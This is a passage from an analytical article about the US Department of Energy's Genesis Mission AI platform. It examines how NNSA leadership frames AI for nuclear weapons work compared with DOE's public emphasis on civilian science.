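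In April 2026 Williams told a House subcommittee that NNSA would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on weapons production. He still praised stewardship and promised to keep maintaining the current stockpile. In the same testimony he said Genesis would "usher in a new golden age of scientific discovery", and in the next sentence he discussed using AI for weapons designs, evidently seeing no conflict between the two.

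Williams was blunter at a 2026 symposium on strategic weapons hosted by the three weapons laboratories. "The era of primarily emphasizing Stockpile Stewardship is over," he said in *Remarks at SW21*. He said the country needed "more, different, and better" nuclear capabilities, and that a new NNSA team aimed to provide two by 2028. The Institute for Progress listed "more and better nuclear weapons" among the aims of the challenges. The text of the challenges does not go that far, but the phrase is close to what Williams, as NNSA's head, wants for the arsenal.

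Williams also said in the speech that NNSA would spend $600 million on AI "this year alone", the largest figure yet for AI in the weapons agency, and that all its AI efforts would "move through Genesis". The $600 million is about twice the amount in DOE's call for civilian research projects and more than five times the $115 million that Congress gave NNSA for AI in 2025.

Williams said the $600 million was for AI "in our programs", so much of it probably comes from budgets that NNSA would have had anyway, and some may go to nonproliferation. The full sum therefore should not be added to the cost of Genesis. Moving a project through Genesis could mean only that the mission coordinates it. Still, if Williams meant what he said, the weapons side of Genesis is much larger than one would infer from the sums officially labelled as Genesis.

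### The "dark side" remark

At an AWS summit on 30 June, Williams talked about running "the dark side" of Genesis, most likely meaning the classified side. According to FedScoop, he went on to talk about protecting NNSA's assets while "always keeping pace" with the best tools in industry.

He compared AI to a river, with industry in the middle, where the current is fastest. An agency that builds its own separate system drifts towards the bank, and by the time it finishes, industry has moved on. NNSA therefore has to keep its secrets apart from everyone else's data, but it would fall behind if it kept its technology apart too. Its new classified cloud is an attempt to protect those secrets while keeping up with industry.

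### Livermore's "Manhattan Project II"

Some people at the weapons laboratories were promoting a similar programme that put deterrence first. In 2025, Bremer of Livermore proposed a "Manhattan Project II" in an early version of the slides for *A National Security AI Platform*. It would connect AI models, data, supercomputers, experiments and manufacturing. The slides do not mention Genesis, and Bremer probably wrote them before Trump's order, because he expected teams to start work in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September.

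| Livermore's three goals | DOE's three pillars |
|---|---|
| "Agile Deterrence" | National security |
| Critical materials | Discovery science |
| Energy dominance | Energy dominance |

Under the first goal, Bremer wanted the United States to surpass its adversaries in "weapon design, production, and reaction time". Science appears throughout the slides, but mostly as a way to reach the other goals. Bremer planned to begin with $115 million from NNSA and $150 million from DOE's Office of Science, the same amounts Congress provided in its July 2025 law.

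The matching sums and design are good evidence that Livermore's proposal and Genesis drew on the same plans and money. They also show that at least one weapons laboratory wanted such a platform for designing and making weapons from the beginning, but not that the White House or DOE's leaders adopted the proposal or shared its priorities. A weapons laboratory asking for money will naturally put weapons first, and Bremer was still asking for "executive demand" to start the project.

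Genesis also has civilian origins. insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum ‘Genesis Mission’ Research Platform* (2025) traces it to the Integrated Research Infrastructure, a plan for a national scientific supercomputing network that DOE proposed in 2020 and the Biden administration continued. Both accounts of the origins can be true, since the civilian and weapons laboratories had each been working to connect their computers and data.

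### Played down, but published

Scientific American's contrast between the mission's branding and its challenges could lead readers to suspect that DOE is using science to play down weapons work. A defender of DOE could reply that nothing is hidden, because national security is one of the mission's three pillars and DOE published the challenges itself. Each reading is hard to reconcile with some of the official statements.

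| Official statement | If DOE plays down weapons | If DOE is simply being open |
|---|---|---|
| The launch release names the nuclear stockpile | Hard to explain | Expected |
| NNSA announces that it wants faster weapons development | Hard to explain | Expected |
| The list of challenges has "Nuclear Deterrence" in a title | Hard to explain | Expected |
| The website's security examples leave out warheads | Expected | Hard to explain |
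| DOE sums up the mission as "All to accelerate scientific discovery" | Expected | Hard to explain |
| DOE's February release does not mention that the old nuclear records include weapons tests | Expected | Hard to explain |

The February release is useful evidence because DOE had to choose which challenges to advertise. It picked nine of the 26, only one of which belongs to NNSA, while a proportional selection would have included about three. A random draw of nine would include one or none from NNSA about 13% of the time, so the low number may be due to chance. The wording is more informative, since DOE had described the same records in the full document as including weapons tests. DOE also quoted Gil in the main text and put Williams's comment about "modernizing our nuclear deterrent" at the end, among additional quotes for the media.

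Part of the difference comes from the two men's jobs, since each mostly talks about the part of DOE that he runs. Gil and Williams both spoke at AWS events in June, presumably to similar audiences, and still described Genesis very differently. Gil also used "internet of science" at a summit held by a national-security think tank, according to SCSP's *America's Next Discovery Engine*. He does sometimes discuss the weapons agency. An outline of his interview on the podcast Memos to the President lists nuclear security among DOE's main jobs. In July he said NNSA would combine the shared AI infrastructure with its own research challenges, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026).

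That explanation works for speeches but not for the website, which represents the whole department. DOE does play down the weapons work there. Even the launch release mentions only the "safety and reliability" of the stockpile, which sounds like maintenance. By contrast, NNSA talks about developing weapons faster, and DOE promises "new weapons systems" in the challenges. People who rely on the most visible descriptions could learn that Genesis involves nuclear weapons without learning that it is meant to help produce new ones.

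DOE and NNSA put this information on public websites, so it isn't hidden, but what they emphasise can affect who learns of it. A university chemist who reads only the Genesis home page could share a model on the platform without realising that warhead designers may reuse it. Chemists need to know this before they decide whether to share, because some would be glad to help and others would refuse.

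The emphasis also works against a stated goal of NNSA's head, Williams, who ended his symposium speech by telling the weapons community that it had "work to do to explain to the American people what we're doing" and that winning public support might be its most important task. Adding an example about warheads to the Genesis website would be an easy first step.
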